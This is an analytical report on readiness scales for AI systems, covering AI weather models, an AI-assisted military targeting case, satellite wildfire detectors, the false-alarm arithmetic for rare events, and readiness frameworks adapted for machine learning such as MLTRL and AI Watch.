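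The handbook's chart requires every earlier milestone to be complete, but its text allows some projects to jump from level 2 or 3 to level 8 or 9. This exception is meant for research that informs a regulation or a decision about natural resources, where there may be no prototype to demonstrate. Skipping the levels in between is reasonable for a scientific report, but for software that issues warnings it would mean skipping the tests.

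The handbook also acknowledges that the ultimate user is often the general public, not the unit that deploys the system, so it recommends involving social scientists early. But the public cannot sign an approval, so in practice an operator inside the agency will sign at level 8.

NOAA has checked how well its staff apply these definitions. It found that seven of the 77 transitions its research office counted as complete in fiscal year 2019 did not meet the definition. Most of the seven had passed on knowledge rather than a product. The 91 per cent accuracy was the best in four such reviews. In another memorandum, NOAA says that a finished transition must have an identifiable end user, even one as vague as "the public", and that producing data is usually not enough. These reviews tested whether somebody had adopted the research, but not whether the adopters made better decisions afterwards.

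The handbook dates from 2017. According to NOAA's current page on the subject, the policy has since moved to another order, NAO 216-115A. The agency still uses nine levels.

### AI weather models enter service

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of machine learning moving from research into routine public service. A conventional forecast starts from an analysis, which is a best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere based on observations. A supercomputer then applies the equations of physics to that estimate. A machine-learned model starts from the same kind of analysis but forecasts from what it has learned, using decades of past weather, about how one state tends to follow another.

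The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation on 25 February 2025. The Financial Times article *Weather forecasting takes big step forward with Europe's new AI system* (2025) reported that an experimental version had been tested for 18 months and was about 20 per cent more accurate on key predictions. ECMWF (2025) reported that the model beat leading physics-based models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, but gave the gains as "up to 20%", which is the best result rather than the typical one. AIFS also needs roughly a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

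ECMWF has kept its physics-based model running alongside the AI model, so forecasters can compare the two every day. This is more informative than shadow mode in one respect, because people can use both outputs and see which serves them better. It is also safer than replacing the old model, because a forecaster who distrusts one model can use the other.

The two models are less independent than they appear in this arrangement. ECMWF says that AIFS relies on the physics-based system for its training data and for the analysis from which each forecast starts. An error in that analysis could therefore cause errors in both models' forecasts. ECMWF also could not retire the physics-based system and keep AIFS as it is, because AIFS would have no analysis to start from.

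A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so forecasting centres also run ensembles, which are sets of slightly varied forecasts. ECMWF's AI ensemble, with 51 members, became operational on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) again reported gains of up to 20 per cent, including for surface temperature, but the AI ensemble runs at a lower resolution than the physics-based one. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, describes how the first machine-learned models tended to produce overly smooth weather maps that lacked the small-scale features seen in observations. A smooth map can score well on average even if it misses a small, violent storm that a flood manager may need to see.

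NOAA followed in December 2025 with three models. The first is an AI version of its main global forecast, made by fine-tuning a model from Google DeepMind (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). The second is an AI ensemble with 31 members, and the third is a hybrid that combines this ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one. Reprints of NOAA's announcement differ on how good the AI ensemble is. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes its skill as "comparable" to that of the existing ensemble, using 9 per cent of the computing resources. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that, in early results, it extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. The hybrid is more convincing, since it consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensembles in initial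 testing.

The phrases "early results" and "initial testing" suggest limited evidence for models already in operation. By comparison, National Weather Service slides on a new hurricane model show about four years of development, testing and evaluation, including trials in real-time forecasts. NOAA's shorter record is easier to accept because the hybrid keeps the physics-based ensemble in use, but that record would be a weaker basis for removing the old models.

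All these scores measure forecasts against the weather or other forecasts. They are strong evidence for the technical half of the ARL, but they don't show that anyone evacuated a town sooner or released water at a better time. A forecasting centre can reasonably call a model operational when its own forecasters use it routinely. An electricity company or flood authority that uses the same data has its own decision to make, and its application has a separate ARL. ECMWF made a similar distinction when it released the AI ensemble. In a notice quoted in WeatherBELL's *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble v1 Release and More*, it urged users to read a list of known problems before considering the data for operational use.

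The models also change quickly. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that a 2025 revision added physical constraints that substantially improved forecasts of rain and snow. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF moved both of its AI models to version 2. A flood authority that spent a year learning how the first version behaves may have to do so again for the new one. NASA does not specify in its milestones whether the ARL should fall in the meantime.

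### Routine use can coexist with harm

None of the nine levels sets a maximum error rate, requires an estimate of the consequences of a false alarm, or specifies how old the data may be. A careful partner could add such conditions when it describes its decision at level 3 or gives its approval at level 8. But an application could reach level 9 without them and keep that rating even while contributing to a disaster.

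Something close to this may have happened in the US-Israeli war on Iran. The US military selects targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses AI to combine intelligence and recommend targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with its help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

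The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab was among the sites hit on the first day, 28 February 2026. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. O'Connor gives 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while Air Force Times cites UN and Iranian officials who put the toll at 168 or more.

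The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite pictures analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times, and by the time of the strike the school had its own website. The attacking military had not updated its record of the site to reflect these changes, and *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) identifies this as the basic problem.

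Press accounts of how the record led to a strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake was probably an ordinary human error of war. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the outdated intelligence. By September, journalists were describing an internal Pentagon review. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that the review blamed old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven, and found that US personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026)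 reported that investigators found stale satellite imagery had also contributed.

The public cannot check these accounts because the Pentagon had not released its findings as of 26 November. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Airwars notes that, as of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm.

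Reliance on Maven could have contributed to the strike even if the software worked as designed. Software that accurately passes on an old record has no fault in the usual engineering sense. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people around them may have been unable to keep up. A TRL assessor would roughly ask whether the software works. An ARL is supposed to cover how the data, software, staff and decisions work together, which is where the reported failures lie.

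Nobody has published an ARL for Maven, and the Pentagon had no obligation to use a NASA scale designed for environmental data. Maven is still a fair test of what the definition of level 9 would allow. Commanders used the system in real decisions throughout the first month of the war. On a plain reading, that satisfies "sustained use", and the strike on the school would not have lowered the score.

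The earlier milestones might have helped, depending on how the assessors applied them. At level 3, a thorough description of the decision would have included how often the military struck the wrong building before it had Maven, and how it checked old records. The reported warnings and staff cuts are organisational problems, which belong at level 4. But a project completes that milestone once, and no later level requires another check if the organisation loses staff the solution depends on.

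Reaching levels 5 and 6 might even have weakened human review of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries deploy such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators then have very little time to review each one. If developers project speed as the improvement, they will earn the higher level by demonstrating faster targeting, which would leave less time for that review.

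Better object recognition would probably not have saved the school either. According to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, specialists say Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are undated and may be old. But the reported error was about what the building was for, and a program could recognise the building perfectly and still give it the wrong label from an outdated file.

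AI weather models are safer in this respect for reasons that have little to do with readiness levels. Each forecast starts from a fresh analysis of the atmosphere, and within days it can be checked against the actual weather. A targeting system gets no such check unless somebody goes back to look. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

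## Can a detector be ready for orbit but not for emergency decisions?

Sending a fire engine to a fire detected from orbit depends on the sensor, the onboard classifier (the neural network that identifies fires), the radio downlink, the alert and the dispatcher's decision. Engineers can raise the TRL of the first three by testing equipment, but only a fire service can supply the evidence that raises the ARL of the dispatcher's decision, so the two scores can differ widely.

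| Link | Scale that rates it | Evidence that would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | TRL | Images from orbit that meet stated limits on sensitivity and position |
| Onboard classifier | TRL | Error rates on the satellite's own images, checked against fires that people on the ground have confirmed |
| Downlink | TRL | Measured delays over many passes, including the failed ones |
| Alert | Both | For the TRL, correct messages that arrive on time; for the ARL, better decisions by the dispatchers who receive them |
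| Dispatch | ARL | Trained staff, the fire service's approval and repeated use in real responses |

Technology and application readiness levels both apply to the alert. Its coordinates and timing are engineering matters, but a dispatcher also has to know whether a forest fire or a farmer burning stubble triggered it.

### The ACTIONS project

The wildfire safety case by Hawkins and colleagues came out of ACTIONS, a project of the Glasgow company Craft Prospect and the University of York. The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* describes the problem as one of trust, because a satellite is only occasionally in contact with the ground and nobody can check each of its decisions in real time.

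Satellites that detect fires on board can send alerts sooner. FIRMS, NASA's online fire-mapping service, takes about three hours to report a fire after a satellite has observed it, and its satellites pass over a given place only once every 14 hours to two days. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a fire could take around 51 hours to be reported. A satellite with its own classifier could send 30 alerts in 0.12 seconds, while sending 30 full images would take an entire eight-minute pass over the ground station.

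To argue that the classifier was safe enough, the team used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method that York researchers had developed with advice from industry. Older software assurance methods work only if engineers can trace each requirement to the code, people can understand the code, and standard measures of test coverage are meaningful. Hawkins and colleagues argue that neural networks meet none of these conditions. Engineers using AMLAS build the safety argument from requirements, data and test results, and present it as a diagram that breaks each claim into smaller claims until evidence can support them.

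The first stage, scoping, sets requirements for the whole service. The ACTIONS service had to identify 95 per cent of the fires its instrument captures, locate a fire to within 200 metres, inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start, and report no more than 52 false fires a month. The team left the three-hour limit out of the classifier's safety case because it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how fast messages travel. Donnell (2022), in *Requirements and design considerations for edge applications on EO missions*, reported that the service could meet the limit with 188 satellites and one ground station, but the design in the safety case has eight satellites. The classifier's safety case could therefore succeed even if the warnings arrived too late.

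In the second stage, engineers turn these demands into requirements that a model can meet. The 200-metre limit became a rule that no part of a predicted fire may lie six pixels or more outside the real one. The team also listed the conditions in which the detector had to work, including different seasons, land types and amounts of cloud. They excluded night, faint fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. These limits are reasonable for a first design, but they considerably narrow what "95 per cent" covers, because fires start small and some start after dark.

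Third, the training data were pictures that the Landsat 8 satellite took of South America in 2018, from parts of Chile and Argentina with temperate rainforest like Oregon's. Rules applied to the infrared bands labelled the fires, and nobody corrected the labels by hand. Hawkins and colleagues warn that some hot spots in cities are probably mislabelled as fire. Because burning pixels are rare, the team also included a larger share of pictures with fire than a satellite would normally capture. That helps a model learn to recognise fire, but it makes the data a poor guide to how many of a day's alerts would be real.

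In the fourth stage, learning, the team tried several versions of a network that labels each pixel as fire or not. An early version missed significant areas of fire, so they cut the pictures into smaller tiles, 48 pixels across. On 1,000 test tiles, the chosen model missed eight fires and raised no false alarms. Donnell's slides give what appears to be the same result with the errors reversed, with every fire found and 0.8 per cent of the fire-free cases wrongly labelled as fire. The difference matters a great deal, as the arithmetic below shows.

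The criterion for counting a fire as found was also lenient. The team required an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.3, a threshold they chose after analysing the scores. IoU is the area that the predicted and labelled fires share, divided by the total area they cover.

For the fifth stage, verification, people from another organisation collected new pictures from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, southern New England and the Canadian prairies. Every urban picture failed, with many false detections. One other picture failed because the predicted fire was in the wrong position, and the team could not explain why. The verifiers chose no fires between 30 and 100 metres across, a range of sizes the requirements cover.

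Independent testers had found a serious weakness that 1,000 in-house tiles had not revealed, which is a good argument for AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the detector was unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should record this as a limit on its use. The limit could matter a great deal. Hall, Pack and colleagues (2025) count about 44 million US homes at risk from fires where settlements meet wild land, in *Wildfire Intelligence Capability Gap Analysis*, a study by the Aerospace Corporation and six other US research bodies. But the results from Tokyo do not settle how the detector would perform at the edge of a small town in the Oregon woods.

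The evidence is thinnest for the last stage, deployment. The team had not put the detector on a satellite, so they ran it in a hardware-in-the-loop simulator using real Landsat images of Oregon. Murray Ireland, who led the project, argues that a sufficiently faithful simulation can substitute for testing in the real setting when engineers cannot test there. The in-orbit demonstrations Donnell listed for 2023 were of cloud detection, not fire detection.

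The simulation also lacked a reliable record of which fires were real. The team had hoped to compare the detector's results with those of FIRMS, but the satellites had passed over at different times, so the team inspected the pictures by eye instead. Many cases were ambiguous, so the team scored them at three levels of strictness. The detector made 921 separate detections.

| Scoring | Missed fires | False alarms |
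|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The critical scoring produced 96 false alarms, almost twice the limit of 52 a month, though Hawkins and colleagues write that it "marginally missed" the limit. The count also seems to come from a single simulated pass over Oregon, not a month of passes. The limit was already generous, since FIRMS produces 52 false alarms in an average month across the whole United States. Donnell gives 53 false alarms for the moderate scoring instead of 27. The simulation is decent evidence that the detector misses few of the fires a person can see in the same picture, but it barely narrows down the false-alarm rate.

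### Detectors that have reached orbit

The Canadian team behind the smoke-spotting satellite has gone further than ACTIONS by putting its models in space, but its pre-launch tests were much smaller. Heydrich and colleagues labelled 136 pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellites and 33 from an aircraft, and kept a tenth of each set for testing, or about 14 satellite pictures and 3 aircraft pictures. On the satellite pictures, the better of their two models classified 95.1 per cent of pixels correctly but had an IoU of only about 65 per cent. They consider the IoU more informative. Most pixels contain no fire, so a program that never detected fire would also score well on accuracy.

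The labels are a bigger problem than the size of the test. The team labeled a pixel as fire if its brightness in one infrared band exceeded a threshold, and the model received that same band as an input. The model's score therefore measures how well it reproduced a brightness rule, which can give wrong results when there is bright cloud or smoke. The team has since designed a better way to label the images.

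In December 2025 the satellite photographed smoke plumes over north-eastern Australia. Heydrich and colleagues give no accuracy figure for fire detection in orbit. They were also still building the software that matches each picture to a position on the map, and a dispatcher would not get dependable coordinates without it. An assessor might rate the satellite TRL 7 for running neural networks in space but only TRL 4 for finding fires.

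The team took advice from experienced wildfire specialists on the form of the data, and an Indigenous partner organisation, Eagle Flight Network, asked remote communities what they needed. The communities emphasised early warning and reliability in places with little ground infrastructure. In an earlier survey for another Canadian satellite, fire managers asked for data within 30 minutes if possible and two hours at most. Demonstrations with users are still to come.

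The non-profit Earth Fire Alliance runs FireSat, the largest of these efforts, and the company Muon Space builds the satellites. A pilot satellite was launched in March 2025 and the first three operational ones on 7 July 2026. That day Muon Space (2026) announced that the launch "begins regular wildfire detection service", and Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California's wildfire defense blasts off* (2026) promised firefighters "faster, more precise intelligence". The alliance was more cautious in its own announcement, which the magazine HeliOps carried. It allowed about three months for testing, after which fire agencies and scientists in an early-adopter group would receive data in the last quarter of the year. Earth Fire Alliance's *Newsroom* lists the introduction of a calibration and validation campaign on 22 October. In July, then, "operational" described what the satellites were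 for, since dispatchers could not yet use them.

The satellites' first pictures show that a correct detection may not be an emergency. Earth Fire Alliance (2026) reported on 16 September that the satellites can detect fires as small as 5 by 5 metres, about two parking spaces. Near Dubbo in New South Wales, they found several small fires on farmland, which the alliance associates with deliberate land-management burning. In Portugal, they found a single hotspot, which local partners confirmed was a small wildfire in its final stages. An engineer would count all of these detections as successes, but a dispatcher who sent a crew to each would have wasted most or all of the trips. A more sensitive instrument will find more fires of this kind.

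The public evidence on errors is one-sided so far. Muon Space's *Earth Fire Alliance Releases First Wildfire Images from FireSat* describes the pilot satellite as able to tell wildfires from industrial heat sources. Google, whose charitable arm has given over $15 million, reports that the satellite spotted small fires invisible to existing satellites. Both organisations have a stake in the project, and a selection of successful images does not show how many fires the satellite missed or how often it was wrong.

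Infrequent coverage also limits the service. According to planning slides hosted by the National Academies, three satellites revisit a place every 12 hours, and the full fleet of 52 would do so every 20 minutes. For now, a fire that starts just after a pass could burn for half a day before FireSat detects it.

The ratings in the next table are the author's estimates from the published evidence, and no assessor has reviewed them. The ARLs apply only to sending crews to fires.

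| System | TRL | ARL | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIONS | 4 for the detector | 2 | It worked in simulation but failed on urban pictures. The team had an intended use but did not document how a particular fire service decides. |
| Canadian satellite | 4 for finding fires | 2 | The models run in orbit without a published error rate there. Users have described their needs but not yet tried the product. |
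| FireSat | 8 for the sensor | 6 at most | The final satellites work in space, and calibration continues. Level 7 needs a demonstration in a fire agency's real decisions. |

FireSat's ARL could differ from one agency to the next. StateScoop's *As wildfire satellites enter orbit, early adopter states prepare for new data* describes US states preparing to receive the data. FireSat could reach level 7 in the first state to use an alert in a live response while remaining at a lower level in neighbouring states.

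### Why most alerts can be false

A detector with excellent test results can still produce mostly false alarms, because fires are rare. Suppose satellites examine 1,000,000 image tiles a day, 10 of which contain fires. The detector finds 95 per cent of the fires and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other tiles.

The detector will find 9.5 fires on an average day (10 × 0.95) and raise about 1,000 false alarms (999,990 × 0.001). The chance that any one alert is real is therefore 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5, or 0.9 per cent. The detector still classifies 99.9 per cent of the tiles correctly, and its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure.

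One ACTIONS satellite would process a million tiles in about an hour of imaging, because it would take a picture every five seconds and each picture would yield over 1,400 tiles. The project's internal test would not have ruled out a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a test on 1,000 fire-free tiles would produce one false alarm on average, and more than a third of such tests would produce none. If Donnell's version of the test result is correct, the false-alarm rate was 0.8 per cent, which would mean about 8,000 false alarms per million tiles.

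A service could reduce false alerts by having a satellite photograph each flagged place again and sending an alert only if the detector flags it twice. The benefit depends on whether the detector's errors on the two photographs are independent.

| Check | Fires reported per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second look, independent errors | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
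| Second look, half of the false alarms always recur | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |
| One look, then a human analyst | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |

If the errors are independent, a second look greatly reduces false alarms but misses about one more fire every two days. But a hot factory roof will probably look just as much like a fire on the next pass. In the third row, half of the false alarms come from such places, and the second look helps very little. The ACTIONS results suggest that this case is more realistic, because the detector failed on every urban picture, and a second look with the same model would probably repeat the mistake. A different kind of sensor or a map of known heat sources should help more, although a map that suppresses alerts from a factory would also hide a real fire there.

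Confirming a fire with a second satellite pass also takes time. With three FireSat satellites, the next pass could be 12 hours away, but fire managers want their data within two hours. A fleet that revisits every 20 minutes could confirm a fire quickly enough.

The analyst in the last row keeps 95 per cent of the real fires and rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms. These figures are also invented. About half of the remaining alerts are real, and a dispatcher could work with that, perhaps by phoning someone nearby before sending a crew. But at one minute per picture, checking 1,010 alerts would take 17 hours a day. An ACTIONS satellite could also send only about 30 full pictures to the ground per pass, although Donnell's design attaches a low-resolution thumbnail to each alert as well.

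Whether a 0.9 per cent chance is good enough depends on what somebody does with the alert. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *B* the benefit of responding to a real fire and *C* the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which in the one-look case means the benefit must be more than about 105 times the cost.

Re-tasking a satellite, or ordering it to photograph the same place again, could easily pass that test. A wasted picture uses a little power and a place in the queue, and the next picture may catch a fire early. The University of York lists re-tasking among the uses of onboard detection. No person has to approve each order, so the detector could suit this job as it is, provided that 1,000 extra pictures a day do not displace more useful ones.

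Sending a crew is different, even though one big fire might do more than 105 times as much damage as a wasted trip costs. The formula treats each alert separately, but no fire service has enough crews to answer 1,000 false alarms a day. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that operators who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones or turn the system off.

### What keeps fire services from acting

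Hall and colleagues list low user trust in products that rely on "new" technology among the limits on US wildfire intelligence. They do not measure this distrust or explain where it comes from, but the arithmetic suggests that users distrust the products because they are often wrong. A dispatcher who distrusts a service that is wrong 99 times out of 100 has judged it correctly, and training that dispatcher to trust it more would make the service more dangerous.

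An agency can find out how far to trust the alerts by running the service in shadow mode for a fire season. Staff would log every alert and compare it with emergency calls, camera images and reports from crews. This would show how many alerts were real, how many fires the satellites missed and how often the alert arrived before the first phone call. The last figure may be the most useful, since even an accurate alert is worth little if someone has already reported the fire. The log would also supply the baseline that ARL 3 requires, which none of the three projects has published.

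Much of the remaining work lies outside the satellite. Hall and colleagues interviewed fire chiefs, forecasters and other specialists, and conclude that the United States can make significant progress without "technology miracles". They found that federal, state, tribal and local agencies lack a shared picture of a fire, that people still have to check data quality by hand, and that no central federal body has the budget to buy satellite data at scale. Many wildfires also burn where there is no mobile coverage, so a dispatcher could trust a correct alert and send a crew, but then have no reliable way to tell them that the fire had moved.

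## How was the scale changed for machine learning?

Engineers who have tested one valve can usually expect the next one made to the same drawings to behave the same way. Many TRL judgements rely on expectations like this, and machine learning undermines them. A trained model's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its code, yet NASA's definitions set almost no conditions for the data.

Training also involves chance. Developers start it from random numbers, so training the same network twice on the same data can produce two different models. The starting number, called the random seed, can have a "massive effect" on systems that learn by trial and error, according to Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. Two models can also get the same test score and then behave differently in service. A good test result is therefore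 stronger evidence about the model tested than about the next model that the same team trains by the same method.

More can go wrong after release. Distribution shift can make a model worse without anyone changing it, for instance when a data supplier changes a file format. When developers change something, they can't easily limit the effect to one part of the model, because the model combines all its inputs. Lavin and colleagues cite a principle from earlier research, "changing anything changes everything". A decline can also go unnoticed. In a recycling app that uses several models in a row, a slight loss of accuracy in the first may make no visible difference until an unusual picture arrives and the whole app fails.

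### MLTRL, a development process with ten levels

Lavin and Renard made an early attempt to deal with these problems in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020). They borrowed NASA's staged reviews but considered the full process "overkill" for most software. A year later, Lavin and a larger group, including engineers from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Microsoft and Spotify, expanded the idea into Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), adding data requirements and several case histories. A peer-reviewed version, *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2022.

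MLTRL has ten levels because it starts at 0, for pure theory.

| Level | Work | Data | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mathematical ideas and a research plan | None required | Whether the mathematics is sound |
| 1 | Small experiments on the method's properties | A sample, which may be synthetic | Scientific rigour |
| 2 | Proof of principle in a simulated setting | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Whether the research claims hold and others can reproduce them |
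| 3 | Prototype code | Much as at level 2, with fixed subsets for testing | Software practice and version control |
| 4 | Proof of concept in a real scenario | Real data, representative of the intended use | Usefulness, limitations, data quality and privacy |
| 5 | Handover from research to product development | As at level 4, prepared for more users | Completed research tests and draft product requirements |
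| 6 | Product-quality code | Data from other sources, and inputs altered to provoke errors | Code, legal compliance and ethics |
| 7 | Integration into existing systems | A fixed reference set, and tests for faulty data | Data pipelines and test suites |
| 8 | Final tests, including shadow mode | Automatic logging of incoming data | Every requirement in turn |
| 9 | Service | Continuous monitoring for shift | At regular intervals, whether any part should go back |

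Developers can use synthetic data up to level 3, but at level 4 they need real data from the intended use. At level 6 they also have to check how well the model works on data from different sources. Level 7 methods include metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's outputs for related inputs are consistent with one another. If engineers turn a picture of a fire upside down, for instance, the detector should find the same fire in its new position. This test doesn't require a correct label for the picture, which helps when labels are scarce or unreliable.

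At the end of each level, reviewers either let the technology "graduate" or list the work that remains. The panel widens as the project advances. The head of the research team decides alone at level 0. Fellow researchers join at level 1 and software engineers at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Each review also includes an ethics checklist. Lavin and colleagues do not require an independent reviewer, so a company could take a product through all ten levels on its own judgement.

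A TRL Card records the results and grows with each review. It lists the project's owners and the versions of the code, model and data, along with things developers often know but don't share, such as biases in the data and situations in which the model fails. The published example describes level 4 software that helps doctors find cancer in slides of brain tissue and classifies the five main types of brain cancer with an accuracy above 97 per cent. The card lists "S. Wozniak" and "S. Jobs" as product owner and reviewer, so its figures are presumably illustrative too. It includes warnings that a human expert must take part, that nobody has yet validated the software for other diseases, and that a change of imaging equipment would require retraining the full model. The last warning would be more useful than the level to a hospital with a different scanner.

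MLTRL keeps the minimum rule but also lets parts return to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". A team may send a part back after integration exposes a gap, reviewers may order a return, and some returns are built into the process. The part then has to pass the reviews again, and training the model on extra data is not enough to pass.

The most useful switchback for safety comes after release, when any change to a component of the deployed version requires a return to level 7 or earlier. This appears to cover retraining, which NASA's definitions leave in doubt. Under this rule, ECMWF could not have given version 2 of its AI weather models the same level as the first version in May 2026 without repeating the integration and pre-release tests. Projects also may not skip levels once they enter the process, whereas most space technologies skip TRL 7.

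### From geometry to brain tissue

The brain-tissue software began at level 0 as mathematical research into how to arrange unlabelled data in curved spaces. The researchers found that one kind, hyperbolic space, sorts data by its natural hierarchy. At level 2 they generated artificial pictures with particular features, and the method showed promise at picking out unusual ones. The reviewers approved applied work, and the team set out to use the method to inspect brain tissue and find defects in metal surfaces.

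Reviews at levels 3 to 5 added requirements that developers often leave until the final trials. Users would need to understand the model's results and see how confident it was, and an expert would have to stay involved. The reviews also identified a possible feedback loop. If doctors submitted mainly the slides they found difficult, the software would receive different images in use from those it was trained on, and retraining it on those slides would reinforce the bias. The team designed tests for this with advice from medical experts.

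The medical project split at level 6, with product engineers going ahead while researchers improved the data processing and consulted clinicians. A pharmaceutical company then took over the software to integrate it into its own systems. Lavin and colleagues give no error rates from that stage and no results for patients. The factory version provides better evidence about distribution shift, because the balance between false alarms and missed defects changed significantly from one site to another. The team added a check for this to its automated tests. Another of their cases is a network of ground cameras that looks for meteors, where fireflies near the Australian and New Zealand stations caused false detections.

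Lavin and colleagues often suggest that the teams would have missed such problems without MLTRL, but they do not compare these projects with similar ones that did not use it. The people who designed the process also chose the examples. The meteor project's machine learning dates from 2017, three years before Lavin and Renard published their version, so they may have fitted some of the levels to the project's history afterwards. The cases are good evidence that teams can follow the process, but weak evidence that it prevents failures. Lavin and colleagues compare MLTRL to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot", which is a modest claim.

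### Readiness depends on the breadth of the task

The European Commission's AI Watch, which monitors the development of AI for the EU, left the nine TRLs almost unchanged and added a second measure, generality. In *AI Watch*, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) argued that a narrow form of an AI technology can be ready while its general form is still basic research. In the second edition, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) wrote that nobody can assign machine translation a TRL, for example, without also stating how general the translator has to be.

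They therefore divided each technology into versions of increasing breadth. Each version has to do everything the previous one could, and also handle a greater variety of tasks or cope with worse conditions, such as background noise. They rated each version's readiness by the best work any company or research team had done, and plotted readiness against generality. The table gives some of their 2022 ratings.

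| Technology | Narrow version | Broader version | General version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-cleaning robot | One task, such as vacuuming: 9 | One task that involves handling objects, such as folding laundry: 3 | Many household chores: 1 |
| Speech recognition | Fixed voice commands: 9 | Free speech in restricted settings: 3 to 7 | Whatever a native speaker would understand: 1 to 3 |
| Virtual assistant | Set written queries on one subject: 9 | Spoken queries on many subjects: 7 to 9 | Open-ended conversation that anticipates the user's needs: 1 to 3 |
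| Driving | Driver aids (SAE levels 1 and 2): 9 | No driver needed in limited conditions (SAE level 4): 4 to 7 | All conditions (SAE level 5): up to 4 |

The ratings are now dated, especially for language. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put the reasoning and common sense of large language models at TRL 1 to 3, but companies now sell general-purpose models that reason through difficult problems and work with text, pictures and sound. The contrast between narrow and general versions is still useful. For example, robot vacuum cleaners reached homes because their makers gave up on a robot that could tidy a room and built one that moves around the floor.

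The method depends on how assessors divide up the task. There is no standard scale of generality, and splitting one large step into three smaller ones makes a technology's progress look smoother. The driving ratings show that a single step can cover very different levels of readiness. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave SAE level 4 cars a typical TRL of 5, although they also reported that Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. A car that carries paying passengers there is well beyond TRL 5 for that area, so the low rating makes sense only for driverless cars in a wider range of places.

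Breadth also matters to funders. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that when a funding programme requires a high TRL, researchers may be tempted to solve a simplified problem in one carefully chosen setting. The score would be correct for that setting, but the solution might not work anywhere else.

General-purpose models make this problem harder because users choose many of the tasks after release. A single TRL for such a model would have to cover everything that anyone might ask of it. A company could more reasonably claim TRL 9 for summarising office emails and a much lower level for taking emergency calls, even if the same model did both. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) offers an example with older and more specialised software. The researchers tried sixteen language tools on aircraft maintenance data from the US Federal Aviation Administration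 without first training them on such data. They rated all of them at TRL 1 or 2, including spaCy, a popular library for processing text. They based the ratings mainly on accuracy, which NASA's assessors would judge against agreed requirements. Even so, a customer who relied on a tool's general reputation would have been misled.

A single ordering from narrow to general may not suit general-purpose models. Each broader version is supposed to include the abilities of the narrower one, but a general-purpose model can solve a hard mathematical problem and then misread a simple form. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recognise that a technology may instead consist of separate niches with no natural order. For a safety-critical use of such a model, assessors would probably have to rate each niche separately.

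### The Unified AI Readiness Level

In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) combined the AI Watch approach, MLTRL and an earlier model that divides readiness into several dimensions. Their Unified AI Readiness Level, published that August, runs from 1 to 9. They designed it so that a person or a language model could rate a project from a written description.

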